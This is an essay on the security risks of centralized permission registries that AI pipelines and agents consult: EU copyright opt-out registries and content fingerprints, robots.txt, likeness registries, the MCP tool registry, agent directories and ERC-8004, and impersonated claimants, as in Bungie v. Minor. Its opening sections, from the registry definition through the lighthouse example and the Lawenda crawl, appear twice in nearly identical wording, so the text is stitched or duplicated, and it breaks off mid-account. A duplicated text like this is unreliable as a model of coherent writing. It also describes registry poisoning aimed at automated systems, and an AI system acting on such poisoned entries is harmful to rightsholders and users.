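# Security risks of centralized permission registries that AI systems trust

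## What a permission registry is and what an AI system assumes when it trusts one

A permission registry is a record, kept by an outside body, of who allows or forbids what. Other systems query it before they act. An entry may concern a drawing, a recording, a person's face or name, a software tool, or an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), for example, proposes that agents act under registered credentials whose limits a bank or email provider would check. In each case a machine acts on the registry's answer, usually with no person reviewing the individual case.

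Most of the demand for permission registries comes from copyright. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, point out that European copyright arises automatically, so there is no public record of which works it protects, who holds the rights or on what conditions. That suited a slow trade between professional intermediaries, but it is a poor fit for software that has to decide about billions of works. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data, including for AI training, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Because mining is allowed unless a rightsholder opts out, keeping a work out of training data depends largely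 on whether the AI developer receives the reservation.

### One drawing, from declaration to lookup

Suppose an illustrator has drawn a lighthouse and does not want AI developers to train on the drawing. She enters a statement in a registry that she holds the rights in the drawing and forbids its use for AI training. The statement is a declaration, and the person or organisation that enters it is the claimant. The operator, the body that runs the registry and decides which declarations to admit, admits hers. Some months later, a developer's pipeline collects images from the web, including a copy of the drawing that a fan has renamed and reposted. The pipeline is the relying system: it queries the registry and acts on the response. The response is a permission signal with one of three values: allowed, allowed on terms, or forbidden. Here the value should be "forbidden", and the pipeline should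 drop the file.

The fan's copy has no caption and is not on the illustrator's website, so the pipeline needs another way to find her entry. The usual proposal is a content fingerprint, a code that software computes from the file's content, so it survives even if the file loses every label. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a commentary on a feasibility study that the European Commission published in 2026, describes how this would work (TDM stands for text and data mining). On the illustrator's side, software computes the fingerprint, creates a record and attaches the opt-out. On the developer's side, software obtains the file, computes the fingerprint in the same way and checks it against the registry.

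The study chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. It combines several codes, including one that reflects the content and one that reflects the file's raw bytes, and can recognise a copy after compression, cropping or a small edit. Because the opt-out is stored in the registry, not in the file, the illustrator can change her mind and have the new answer apply to every copy at once.

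### The alternative: a signal at the source

The established way for a website to refuse crawlers needs no registry. The site publishes a plain text file, robots.txt, that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) requires the file to be at the top level of the site it governs, where in practice only someone who controls the site can put it. The file's location is therefore evidence of its author's authority, and a crawler needs no third party to confirm it. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

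Control of a site is weak evidence of who holds the rights to the works on it. The illustrator can turn crawlers away from her own portfolio, but as Rasin (2025) observes, an artist's works may still end up in training data through Instagram or any other third-party site that has not opted out. The fan who reposted the lighthouse can set any rule he likes for his own page. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) calls people in his position "contentholders", as distinct from rightsholders.

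Even the site's owner may have had no part in setting the signal. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain endings and matched each AI opt-out against the templates of website platforms and hosting firms. Vendor defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. The opt-out appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform switched it on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The finding concerns robots.txt and similar signals, but I see no reason registries would avoid the same problem if platforms come to file entries in bulk for their users.

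## What a permission registry is and what an AI system assumes when it trusts one

A permission registry is a record, kept by an outside body, of who allows or forbids what. Other systems query it before they act. An entry may concern a drawing, a recording, a person's face or name, or a software tool. It may also concern an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that agents act under registered credentials whose limits a bank or email provider would check. In all these cases a machine acts on the registry's answer, usually without a person reviewing the individual case.

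Most of the demand for permission registries comes from copyright. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, point out that European copyright arises automatically, so there is no public record of which works it protects, who holds the rights or on what conditions the works can be used. That suited a slow trade between professional intermediaries, but it works rather badly for software that has to decide about billions of works. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data, including for AI training, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use, by machine-readable means if the work is online. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting those reservations. Because the directive allows mining by default, a great deal depends on whether reservations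 reach the people training the models.

### One drawing, from declaration to lookup

Suppose an illustrator has drawn a lighthouse and does not want AI developers to train on the drawing. She enters a statement in a registry that she holds the rights in the drawing and forbids its use for AI training. This statement is a declaration, and the person or organisation that enters it is the claimant. The operator, the body that runs the registry and decides which declarations to admit, admits hers. Some months later, a developer's pipeline collects images from the web, including a copy of the drawing that a fan has renamed and reposted. The pipeline is the relying system: it queries the registry and acts on the permission signal it receives. The signal has one of three values: allowed, allowed on terms, or forbidden. Here the value should be "forbidden", and the pipeline should drop the file.

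The fan's copy has no caption and is not on the illustrator's website, so the pipeline needs another way to find her entry. The usual proposal is a content fingerprint, a code that software computes from the file's content, so removing the labels does not affect it. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* (TDM stands for text and data mining), a commentary on a feasibility study that the European Commission published in 2026, describes the process. Software on the illustrator's side computes the fingerprint, creates a record and attaches the opt-out. Software on the developer's side obtains the file, computes the fingerprint in the same way and checks it against the registry.

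The study centres on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a fingerprint that has been an ISO standard since 2024. It combines several codes, including one based on the content and another based on the file's raw bytes, and can recognise a copy after compression, cropping or a small edit. Because the opt-out is stored in the registry rather than in the file, the illustrator can change it later, and the change applies to every copy at once.

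### The alternative: a signal at the source

The established way for a website to refuse a crawler is to publish robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) requires the file to sit at the top level of the site it governs, where in practice only someone who controls the site can put it. A crawler therefore needs no registry or other third party to confirm the author's authority. Koster writes that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

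Control of a site is good evidence of authority over the site but poor evidence of rights in the works on it. The illustrator can turn crawlers away from her own portfolio, but as Rasin (2025) observes, an artist's works may still end up in training data through Instagram or other third-party sites that have not opted out. The fan who reposted the lighthouse illustration can set whatever rule he likes for his own site. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) calls people in his position "contentholders", as distinct from rightsholders.

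A site's owner may have had no part in setting its permission signal. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain endings and matched each AI opt-out against the templates of website platforms and hosting firms. Vendor defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a platform switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The study covers robots.txt and similar signals, but the same thing could happen in a registry if platforms filed entries in bulk for their users.

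A signal can also be stored in the file as metadata, which *Content ARCs* (2025) calls a "unit-based" approach. Many platforms strip metadata on upload, so the illustrator has to fall back on the fingerprint. Open Future, a think tank, lists "independence from control over hosting infrastructure" as one advantage of fingerprint-based opt-outs in its answers to a European Commission survey, *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). In the same answer, it adds that the approach depends on whether a registry is available and how it is governed.

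Once a declaration no longer requires control of a website, the illustrator can make one about copies of her drawing she has never seen, and so can anyone else. A stranger would have to break into her site to edit its robots.txt file, but could file a registry entry about her drawing unless something at the registry prevents it.

### Six assumptions

A developer who builds a pipeline to obey the registry's answer takes six things for granted.

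1. The claimant is who it says it is. If somebody else files a declaration in the illustrator's name, she is an impersonated claimant. Digital signatures help less here than one might expect. A signature shows that the holder of a certain key made the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but tying the key to a person takes a separate check. "Cryptographic integrity alone does not establish trust", as Credential Engine and Digital Credentials Consortium's *Issuer Identity Registry Research Report* puts it for digital diplomas.

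2. The claimant holds the right it declares. A person can give his real name, or no name at all, and still claim something he does not own, which makes the entry a false ownership declaration. Downes notes many cases of people putting Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, on content that is not theirs. Operators tend not to promise a remedy. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* quotes the Commission's study to the effect that an EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership", and the prototype that McCarthy and Keller (2026), in *CommonsDB Feasibility Study*, describe detects conflicting entries and refers them back to the suppliers.

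3. The record matches the right object. The fingerprint has to catch a cropped copy of the lighthouse and pass over another artist's lighthouse from the same angle. With a looser match, other people's drawings start to fall under her entry. With a stricter one, altered copies of hers slip past.

4. The admission rules keep out entries made to mislead. Registry poisoning means placing misleading entries in a registry so that the systems reading it act wrongly. The rules have to stop this without shutting out the people the registry is for. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission's study wants enrolment open to any rightsholder, by bulk import or by hand, and each extra check on a hostile upload is also an extra chore for a freelance illustrator.

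5. The operator is honest and nobody has breached it. The checks on identity, ownership and admission all happen on the operator's side, and the pipeline normally sees only their result.

6. The current answer reaches the relying system. The registry has to be running, the connection has to work, and any local copy has to be fresh. If the illustrator registers on Monday, a pipeline that uses Sunday's download will miss her.

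### The arithmetic

Suppose that each assumption holds for 99% of lookups and that the failures are independent of one another. All six then hold with probability 0.99⁶, about 0.941. At least one fails in the remaining 5.9%, so a pipeline that makes 10 million lookups can expect roughly 585,000 with a failure somewhere in the chain. To get the whole chain back to 99%, each link would have to hold about 99.83% of the time. (The 99% is an illustration, not a measurement.)

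The calculation assumes that the six kinds of failure are independent, which affects the total less than one might expect. If they never overlapped, the total would be 600,000, and if they always struck the same lookups, it would be 100,000. The more serious problem is that the assumption hides how failures cluster. Somebody who files in the illustrator's name will nearly always lack the right as well, so the first two assumptions tend to fail together. If the operator is breached on one day in 100, the average risk is the same as a 1% risk spread evenly over lookups, but every answer on that day is suspect. People who file misleading entries choose their targets, so errors will be concentrated on works that somebody has a reason to attack.

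The 585,000 is also a count of lookups that rest on a false assumption, and some of those may still return the right answer, because an impostor might enter the same "forbidden" that the illustrator would have chosen. The assumptions about the claimant don't apply to a work that nobody has registered. Lookups for such works may well be the majority, since only 0.70% to 3.82% of sites in Lawenda's crawl, depending on the country, carried any AI opt-out. So the figure is best taken as a rough indication of how fast small error rates add up.

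### Wrongful refusal and wrongful grant

A registry can wrongly permit a use or wrongly forbid one. A wrongful refusal forbids a use that the true rightsholder or the law permits. For example, a rival might enter "forbidden" in the name of an illustrator who was glad to license her picture of a lighthouse, or a company might claim an engraving so old that copyright no longer covers it. The developer loses material in both cases, the illustrator loses a fee, and the public loses an engraving that belonged to everyone. The rival benefits, as does the false owner, who hopes developers will ask for a licence. A developer with billions of other pictures has little reason to investigate, because losing one hardly affects it.

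A wrongful grant is a signal that permits a use the true rightsholder has not allowed. It harms the illustrator directly. The developer gains a picture but may later be sued for using it. A false claimant can gain money, because a signal of "allowed on terms" may direct the licence fee to the wrong person. Wrongful grants are also harder to undo than wrongful refusals, because removing one drawing's influence from a finished model is much more difficult than adding a wrongly refused drawing to the next training run.

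Where silence counts as permission, as in the EU, a work is wrongly treated as free to use if its opt-out is lost or unmatched, and wrongly treated as off limits if the opt-out is bogus. Stricter admission rules keep out some bogus opt-outs, but they also reject some genuine claimants who cannot produce the paperwork, so their works look free to use.

### Older systems that run on the same assumptions

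Registries built for AI date only from 2022. Four older systems have relied on similar assumptions for decades, and their failures are public.

Web certificates come first because they are the most thoroughly automated. The security specialist Gont explains that a certificate binds a name, such as a web domain, to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority is a body that browsers trust to vouch for that binding. According to Let's Encrypt's *How It Works*, an applicant may have to place a file at a set path on the site, which the authority then looks for from several points on the network. The authority also submits each new certificate to transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists of issued certificates that outsiders can check for errors. A computer can test whether somebody controls a domain but has no comparable test for who drew a picture of a lighthouse, so evidence from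 certificates needs to be read with that difference in mind.

A customer buys a domain name from a registrar, which sends the request to the registry operator that keeps the master database for one ending, such as .org. *Domain Name Industry*, a guide from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, counts over a thousand accredited registrars. Some registrars also sell through resellers, which ICANN does not accredit, so the seller may be two steps away from the operator whose record everyone else consults.

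Internet routing depends on networks announcing to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. Routing registries are databases in which network operators record, among other things, which addresses their networks may announce, and other operators build filters from those entries. The registries began as a debugging aid, and very weak authentication seemed sufficient for that purpose, according to an IETF standards document. Operators later put them to more demanding uses. In *Considerations for Internet Routing Registries (IRRs) and Routing Policy Configuration*, McPherson, Amante and colleagues (2015) found that there was generally no assurance that an entry was valid when someone created it, and that a change could take up to 24 hours to reach the networks that relied on it.

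Copyright takedown in the United States has no central record, but it shows what happens when intermediaries act on declarations first and settle disputes later. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, an online service must promptly remove material after a valid notice if it wants protection from liability for its users' infringements. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the sender need not have registered the work, but must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the owner, and is liable for damages if the notice knowingly misrepresents a use as infringing. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the service then restores the material in ten to fourteen business days unless the sender goes to court. Wrongly removed material may therefore stay down for two working weeks even if the uploader objects within an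 hour.

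## The registries that AI systems are asked to consult

Certificates, domain names, routing registries and takedown notices predate large AI models, but several newer registries are intended for AI developers, models or agents. The EU-wide opt-out registry is still a proposal, and the European Commission has so far published only a feasibility study. The Human Consent Registry for people's likenesses, the official registry of tools for the Model Context Protocol and the ERC-8004 registries of agents already accept entries. Even after a registry starts accepting entries, few systems may consult it, and following its answers is often voluntary.

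### The European duty to look for opt-outs

A provider of a general-purpose model needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine a work that the rightsholder has reserved "in an appropriate manner" under Article 4 of the copyright directive, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026).

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy "to identify and comply with" reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission survey that Open Future answered. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained the power to enforce it a year later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent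 its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

Neither article requires anyone to build or query a registry. The case for registries rests on the word "identify". A provider that checks only the site it is crawling will miss the illustrator's reservation when it finds her lighthouse illustration on the fan's page. If a public registry held the image's fingerprint and her opt-out, a regulator could reasonably ask why the provider had not looked there. It is unsettled whether the provider would then have broken the law. The Commission says the meaning and scope of a reservation "will ultimately be a matter for the Court of Justice".

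Under the directive, only a work's rightsholders can reserve it, so a stranger's opt-out on the lighthouse should have no legal effect. But the pipeline checks only the registry entry. Ignoring a genuine opt-out may bring a lawsuit, while obeying a false one does the provider little harm, so a cautious provider will obey both.

International copyright law limits how far AI systems can rely on a registry. The Commission wants any registry to respect the Berne Convention, a treaty that bars its members from making foreign authors register before they can enjoy copyright. Partly for this reason, the Commission describes the registry as a "complementary means" of opting out. The illustrator could keep using robots.txt or metadata and never register. A pipeline that finds no entry for her drawing would still have to check those other signals before treating the drawing as free to use.

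It's also hard for her to find out whether any provider checked the registry. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which names their crawlers and lists the top 10% of the domains they scraped (small firms can list fewer). The summary can show her that a provider crawled the site where the fan posted his copy, but not whether the pipeline dropped the file. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* makes the related complaint, on behalf of academic publishers, that a registry would leave open how far AI companies comply with the reservations they find.

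### An unfinished list and an undecided case

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, shows to be workable. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols if a standards organisation adopts them or an EU-level process identifies them. The Commission has been running that process since early 2026, and progress has been slow.

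Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology-industry lobby's blog, counts seven candidate opt-out protocols. The European Commission had hoped for agreement after two workshops. It held the first on 2 June and published a summary report within days, as CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) records. The lobby's post says that participants of all kinds disagreed and that the Commission postponed the second workshop. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" as a problem with opt-outs. The organisation, which publishes the Creative Commons licences, wants the EU to develop a standard and a registry together.

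Some of the disagreement is about assumptions that registries also have to make. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that anyone can alter metadata embedded in a file, and that a camera's digital signature doesn't establish who owns the copyright in a photograph, which may belong to an agency. It also warns of contradictory signals, for example when a site sets a flag against all mining while its robots.txt file admits OpenAI's crawler. It would prefer to keep robots.txt and let the IETF improve it. These criticisms of metadata are fair, but robots.txt doesn't establish ownership either. Bitkom (2026), a German technology association, extends the ownership objection to registries, saying that the Do Not Train Registry run by the company Spawning enables fraud because it verifies neither identity nor ownership.

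Meanwhile, the largest developers have moved towards another signal at the source. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes how Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans in late October 2026 to support a mechanism that lets web publishers opt out of AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. If it works, it will probably reduce demand for registries among publishers who control their own sites, but it does little for illustrators whose work appears on other people's sites.

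The Court of Justice may not resolve much of this soon. In Case C-250/25, the Court's first on generative AI, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, alleges that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's press articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training, including whether the mining exception covers it. In a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the judges declare both training questions inadmissible. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

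Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training anyway and considers that it involves acts of reproduction, but he warns that some of his remarks on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The court had not yet ruled when Fernández Carballo (2026) discussed the case in *Beyond AI News Summaries* on 23 November. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling will leave open whether a registry entry counts as an "appropriate manner" of reserving a work.

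Szpunar wants the court to answer the questions about live retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches articles while it composes a reply. He thinks this can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. The distinction between training and live retrieval matters for registries because a training pipeline can check millions of files overnight, whereas a chatbot has to check permission while a user waits. A registry outage that only delayed training would force a chatbot to guess whether it had permission or give up.

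### The registry the Commission has studied

The European Commission put its *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025) out to tender and awarded the contract in April 2025. The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop for interested parties. According to Out-Law News, they found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". They concluded that an EU-level registry based on fingerprints "could be opportune and useful".

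The study describes the two workflows in the lighthouse example. The illustrator fingerprints her work, creates a record and declares an opt-out. The developer takes a file, fingerprints it and looks up the fingerprint. If a work already has an industry identifier, such as a book's ISBN, the record can include it, and that identifier remains the authoritative one. The ISCC fingerprint identifies works like hers that never had an industry identifier.

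The developer's software must download a copy of the drawing before it can compute a fingerprint, so the lookup can keep the drawing out of the training data but can't prevent the copying itself. The study therefore describes a second form of detection that takes place before retrieval, in which a crawler excludes whole web sources that have declared an opt-out. This method needs no fingerprint, but it misses reposted copies, as robots.txt does.

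According to Wolters Kluwer, the fingerprint has three layers besides the content-code and the code for the file's raw bytes. A meta-code captures descriptive data such as a title, a semantic-code reflects similarity of meaning, and an instance-code shows whether anything in the file has changed. An instance-code match is therefore good evidence that two files are identical, while matching content-codes requires judging how much difference to tolerate.

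A rough calculation shows how delicate that judgement is. Software can compare two content-codes by counting the bits in which they differ. Suppose each code has 64 bits, the ISCC's default length for a layer, and that the codes of unrelated pictures behave like random bits. The chance that two unrelated codes differ in at most *d* places is then

(C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*d*)) / 2⁶⁴,

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. For *d* = 8 this is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which seems negligible. But 10 million lookups against a registry of 100 million works make 10¹⁵ comparisons, and the pipeline could expect around 278,000 chance matches. If it accepts only *d* = 4, the expected number falls to about 37, at the price of missing more of the cropped and recoloured copies that the fingerprint was supposed to catch.

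The real figures would probably be worse at either setting, since two artists' pictures of lighthouses have more in common than two random strings. Longer codes, or a second layer as a cross-check, would improve the figures. Bitkom has flagged collisions, in which different works produce matching codes, as a weakness of an existing opt-out protocol that uses the ISCC.

Anyone with a copy of the lighthouse drawing can compute the same fingerprint as the illustrator, so even a perfect match shows only that a claimant has had access to the file, not who drew it. Software can compute the fingerprint in a browser without uploading the picture. This protects unpublished work and fits the study's statement that the registry would not be "a repository of digital assets". It also means that the operator may never see the drawing, and would have to ask for it if two people registered the same fingerprint.

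An entry in the proposed registry would certify that an admitted claimant had attached an opt-out to a code, but it would not certify ownership. How much the entry established about the claimant would depend on the identity checks at enrolment.

The study does cover redress and dispute resolution, which don't require the operator to decide who owns a work. The operator can notify both parties of a conflict and record a settlement or court judgment, but it still has to choose which signal to send during the dispute. Leaving the opt-out in force lets a false owner keep a work out of training data until the dispute ends, while suspending it lets a stranger remove the illustrator's protection by lodging a complaint. If the registry could return more than two values, it could instead mark the entry as disputed and leave the decision to the developer. Wolters Kluwer expects that pipelines will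 need more detailed answers than true or false in any case.

*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) describes a study that recommends a pilot before any wider rollout, starting with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. A developer would see one answer, but how carefully it had been checked would depend on the body that accepted the entry. A collecting society that pays its members royalties already has reasons to know who they are, whereas a body that accepts entries through a web form may know little more than an email address. Unless the search tool shows which body checked an entry and how, the developer has to treat the two alike.

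The study includes indicative cost scenarios, and STM judges that the registry would be "expensive to build and maintain". The Commission has not committed to building one. It will consider next steps in light of the study and the EU Intellectual Property Office's work on copyright infrastructure, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright authority.

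Britain considered something similar in December 2024, when the government favoured a mining exception with opt-outs and looked at a "do not train" registry among other mechanisms. Out-Law News reports that respondents objected that opting out across every platform and every copy would be an impossible burden for individual creators, and the government shelved the proposal. Fingerprints answer part of this objection because one entry covers all recognisable copies of a work, but an illustrator with 2,000 drawings would still have to register each one.

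### A registry for people

Copyright covers an illustrator's drawings but not her likeness. In June 2026, RSL Media opened the Human Consent Registry, where people can choose among three permission levels for AI systems' use of their likeness.

Ownership is easier to establish for a face than for a drawing. Checking a claimant's passport doesn't show whether she made a drawing, but confirming that she is the person pictured is usually enough to show that she may decide how her face is used. If the claimant acts for somebody else, as a manager, a parent or a dead actor's heir would, the operator needs proof of authority as well as identity.

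Matching is harder when an entry covers a person's likeness. Software can compute a code from a drawing's file, but a request to an image model may contain only a name, and thousands of people can share one. If the illustrator is called Anna Kovács and has forbidden any use of her likeness, the model has to work out whether a user who types that name means her, another Anna Kovács who has no objection, or a character in a novel. Comparing faces would help with uploaded photographs, but it would require the registry or the AI company to hold biometric data, and some people look alike. An identity check at sign-up can't resolve this, because the uncertainty is about whom the user means.

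The European duty described above doesn't cover such a registry, because Article 53(1)(c) concerns reservations of works under the copyright directive. The European Commission has said it will examine protection against AI imitations of personal characteristics, possibly through copyright, personality rights or AI policy. Creative Commons argues that copyright is the wrong framework for deepfakes and prefers personality rights. Those rights exist in many countries, so a person may be able to sue over an imitation whether or not she has registered. But the EU so far has no rule requiring a model provider to look her up in a registry first.

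### The official registry of tools for agents

AI agents also consult registries to find software they can use. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, such as a tool for searching a company's calendar or issuing refunds. The project opened its official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025.

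An entry gives a server's name, version and description, and either the place to download it or the web address where it runs. The registry stores this information but not the code, which is usually in a public package repository or on the publisher's own machines.

Each entry's name ties it to something the publisher controls. Publishing under a name that begins with io.github.alice requires logging in to GitHub as alice. Publishing under com.example requires proving control of the domain example.com, through a record in the domain's settings or a file on the website. Certificate authorities apply much the same test before issuing a web certificate. For downloadable servers, the package must also contain the server's registered name, so that a stranger can't list Alice's package as his own.

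An MCP Registry entry shows that the publisher controlled a certain account or domain when it published the entry, and that any listed package points back to the same name. This is stronger evidence of identity than a typed name and email address, and the check is automated. It does not establish the publisher's real-world identity, whether the server works as described, or whether the code is safe. A remotely hosted server can also change its behaviour while its entry stays the same, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account would pass the same check.

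The maintainers leave security scanning largely to the package repositories and to other catalogues that draw on the registry. They designed the registry mainly as a feed for those catalogues, which periodically copy its entries and can add their own ratings or filters. When the maintainers remove a harmful server, they mark its entry as deleted, but a catalogue's users remain exposed until the catalogue copies the change.

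Companies can treat a listing in the registry as a permission, although it isn't one in itself. GitHub, for instance, lets a business restrict its Copilot coding assistant to the MCP servers in a registry that the business selects. A listing there shows that the business's own staff reviewed the server if they built the registry that way, but if the business just copied the public list, a listing shows only that somebody proved control of an account.

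### Directories of agents and the ERC-8004 registries

Agents may also need to find one another. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that an agent from one company could hand a task to an agent from another. Each A2A agent has an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A company can publish its agent's card at a fixed path on its own domain, as websites do with robots.txt, so the card's location is evidence of who published it.

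A directory gathers such cards so that an agent looking for, say, a translator can search them. The A2A standard doesn't prescribe how a directory should work, so directories can have very different admission rules. A bank's internal directory might contain only agents that its security team has approved, while a public one might accept any card in the right format. The Agent Directory Service of AGNTCY, an open-source project, spreads its records over many servers and lets publishers sign them. A signature protects the record from tampering, but the skills listed in it are still the publisher's own claims. The registered credentials that Arbel and colleagues propose would also state what an agent is permitted to do, which a list of skills doesn't show.

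ERC-8004, a draft standard from 2025, is meant to work without an operator that decides who can register. It runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain). The standard defines three registries as smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and apply the same rules to everyone. Developers put the first contracts on Ethereum's main network in early 2026.

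The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a pointer to a file that describes its services. An entry shows that a particular blockchain account owns the number and chose the pointer, but not who controls the account. The owner can optionally prove control of the agent's web domain by posting a matching file there. One person can register as many agents as they are willing to pay fees for. The number is a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an established agent along with the reputation its previous owner built.

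An agent's reputation comes from the Reputation Registry, where clients post scores and short labels for agents. The contract rejects feedback from an agent's registered owner, but it can't recognise an owner who uses a second account. The specification acknowledges this weakness, and its remedy is for readers to choose which reviewers to count, so the same agent can have different scores for different readers. A system that already knows some trustworthy reviewers gets useful information, but a new system that averages all the feedback may be relying on fake reviews from one person.

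The third contract, the Validation Registry, records checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner asks a named validator to check a result, for example by running the computation again, and the validator posts a value from 0 to 100. The entry certifies only that this validator gave this value. The standard leaves it to other systems to reward or penalise validators, so a score of 100 from an unknown validator is very weak evidence that the work is correct.

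The specification acknowledges that all three registries are limited because cryptography can tie an agent to its registration file but can't guarantee that the capabilities in the file work or are harmless. None of the registries requires a legally accountable person behind the agent, either. A bank that finds a well-reviewed payment agent through ERC-8004 would still have to establish separately whose money the agent may move.

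## Impersonated claimants

When a registry accepts that a claimant is who it says it is, it usually relies on three separate facts: identity (which person or company is making the declaration), control (the ability to operate something, such as an email account or a domain name), and authority (the right to speak for whoever owns the work). Each needs different evidence, and a claimant can easily have two without the third.

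### Identity, control and authority

Suppose the illustrator who drew the lighthouse has a human agent who negotiates her commissions. The agent can show a passport and log in to the agency's website, so she would pass tests of identity and control. But if the illustrator dismissed her last spring, the agent no longer has any authority over the drawing, and neither test would detect that.

A publisher that put the lighthouse illustration on a book cover may have a company registration, a domain and a genuine contract with the illustrator, but the contract may cover only printed covers, one country, or a ten-year term that ended in June. A claimant with real authority can also fail verification. A small press that buys another firm's whole catalogue has authority over it from the day of the sale, but it will fail a test that requires control of the old website if the seller never hands the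 site over.

A collecting society licenses works on behalf of many rightsholders and pays them royalties. Its identity is clear, but its members may have authorised it to license photocopying and not AI training. In some countries the law also lets a society license works by people who never joined, unless they object. The same society might therefore be entitled to license the lighthouse in one country but not in another.

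Genuine rightsholders can fail these tests too. The illustrator may have lost access to the email address she registered with. A dead painter's daughter may have full authority under his will but have a different surname on her passport and none of his passwords.

Automated registries mostly test what a claimant controls, because a computer can do this in seconds. The MCP Registry, for example, checks control of GitHub accounts and domains. Verifying identity requires a document, or a credential from somebody who has seen one. Authority, which a developer most needs to know about, usually depends on a private contract that no public database records and that lawyers may interpret differently.

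### Bungie v. Minor

A lawsuit over takedown notices shows the harm an intermediary can do by acting on a claim of authority without checking it. Bungie, which makes the video game *Destiny 2*, encourages fans to post videos that use its footage and music, within limits. A contractor, CSC, sends YouTube takedown notices about uploads that break the rules. In March 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Digital Trails* (2022), YouTube began receiving notices from Gmail accounts that somebody had made to look like CSC's. YouTube removed videos by some of the best-known *Destiny* creators. Other notices targeted Bungie's own channels.

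The sender was Nicholas Minor, a YouTuber known as Lord Nazo. In its *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington put the number of requests at 96 and noted that he admitted sending the notices at issue. The order says he posed as a Bungie employee, while TorrentFreak, drawing on Bungie's complaint, says he imitated the contractor. YouTube would have had reason to act on a notice from either.

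CSC had sent genuine notices against Minor's uploads of the game's soundtrack, and YouTube had closed his channel in early March. He told the court that he had thought an earlier notice was fraudulent and that he couldn't get any information from YouTube. He said he wanted to draw attention to how opaque the process was.

Google, which owns YouTube, was late to check identity. The first large wave of false notices arrived on 17 March. A day later, Google flagged two of them as fraudulent and asked the sender for identity documents. Minor moved to another account and sent more. When Google asked for proof again, he withdrew the notices it had queried. The request evidently deterred him somewhat, but YouTube had already been removing videos by then. TorrentFreak's *Bungie Files Lawsuit to Punish Senders of Fake Destiny DMCA Notices* reports that Google eventually closed the account, began restoring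 the videos and removed the penalties against their uploaders. Google also agreed to make improvements.

Finding out who was responsible took about three months. Bungie first tried the DMCA's subpoena procedure, but it identifies alleged infringers, not the senders of false notices. The company sued unnamed defendants in late March, and on 10 June Google gave Bungie its records of the accounts. They showed repeated access from one home internet address in Rocklin, California. Bungie matched that address to a *Destiny* player who had ordered a soundtrack for delivery in the same town.

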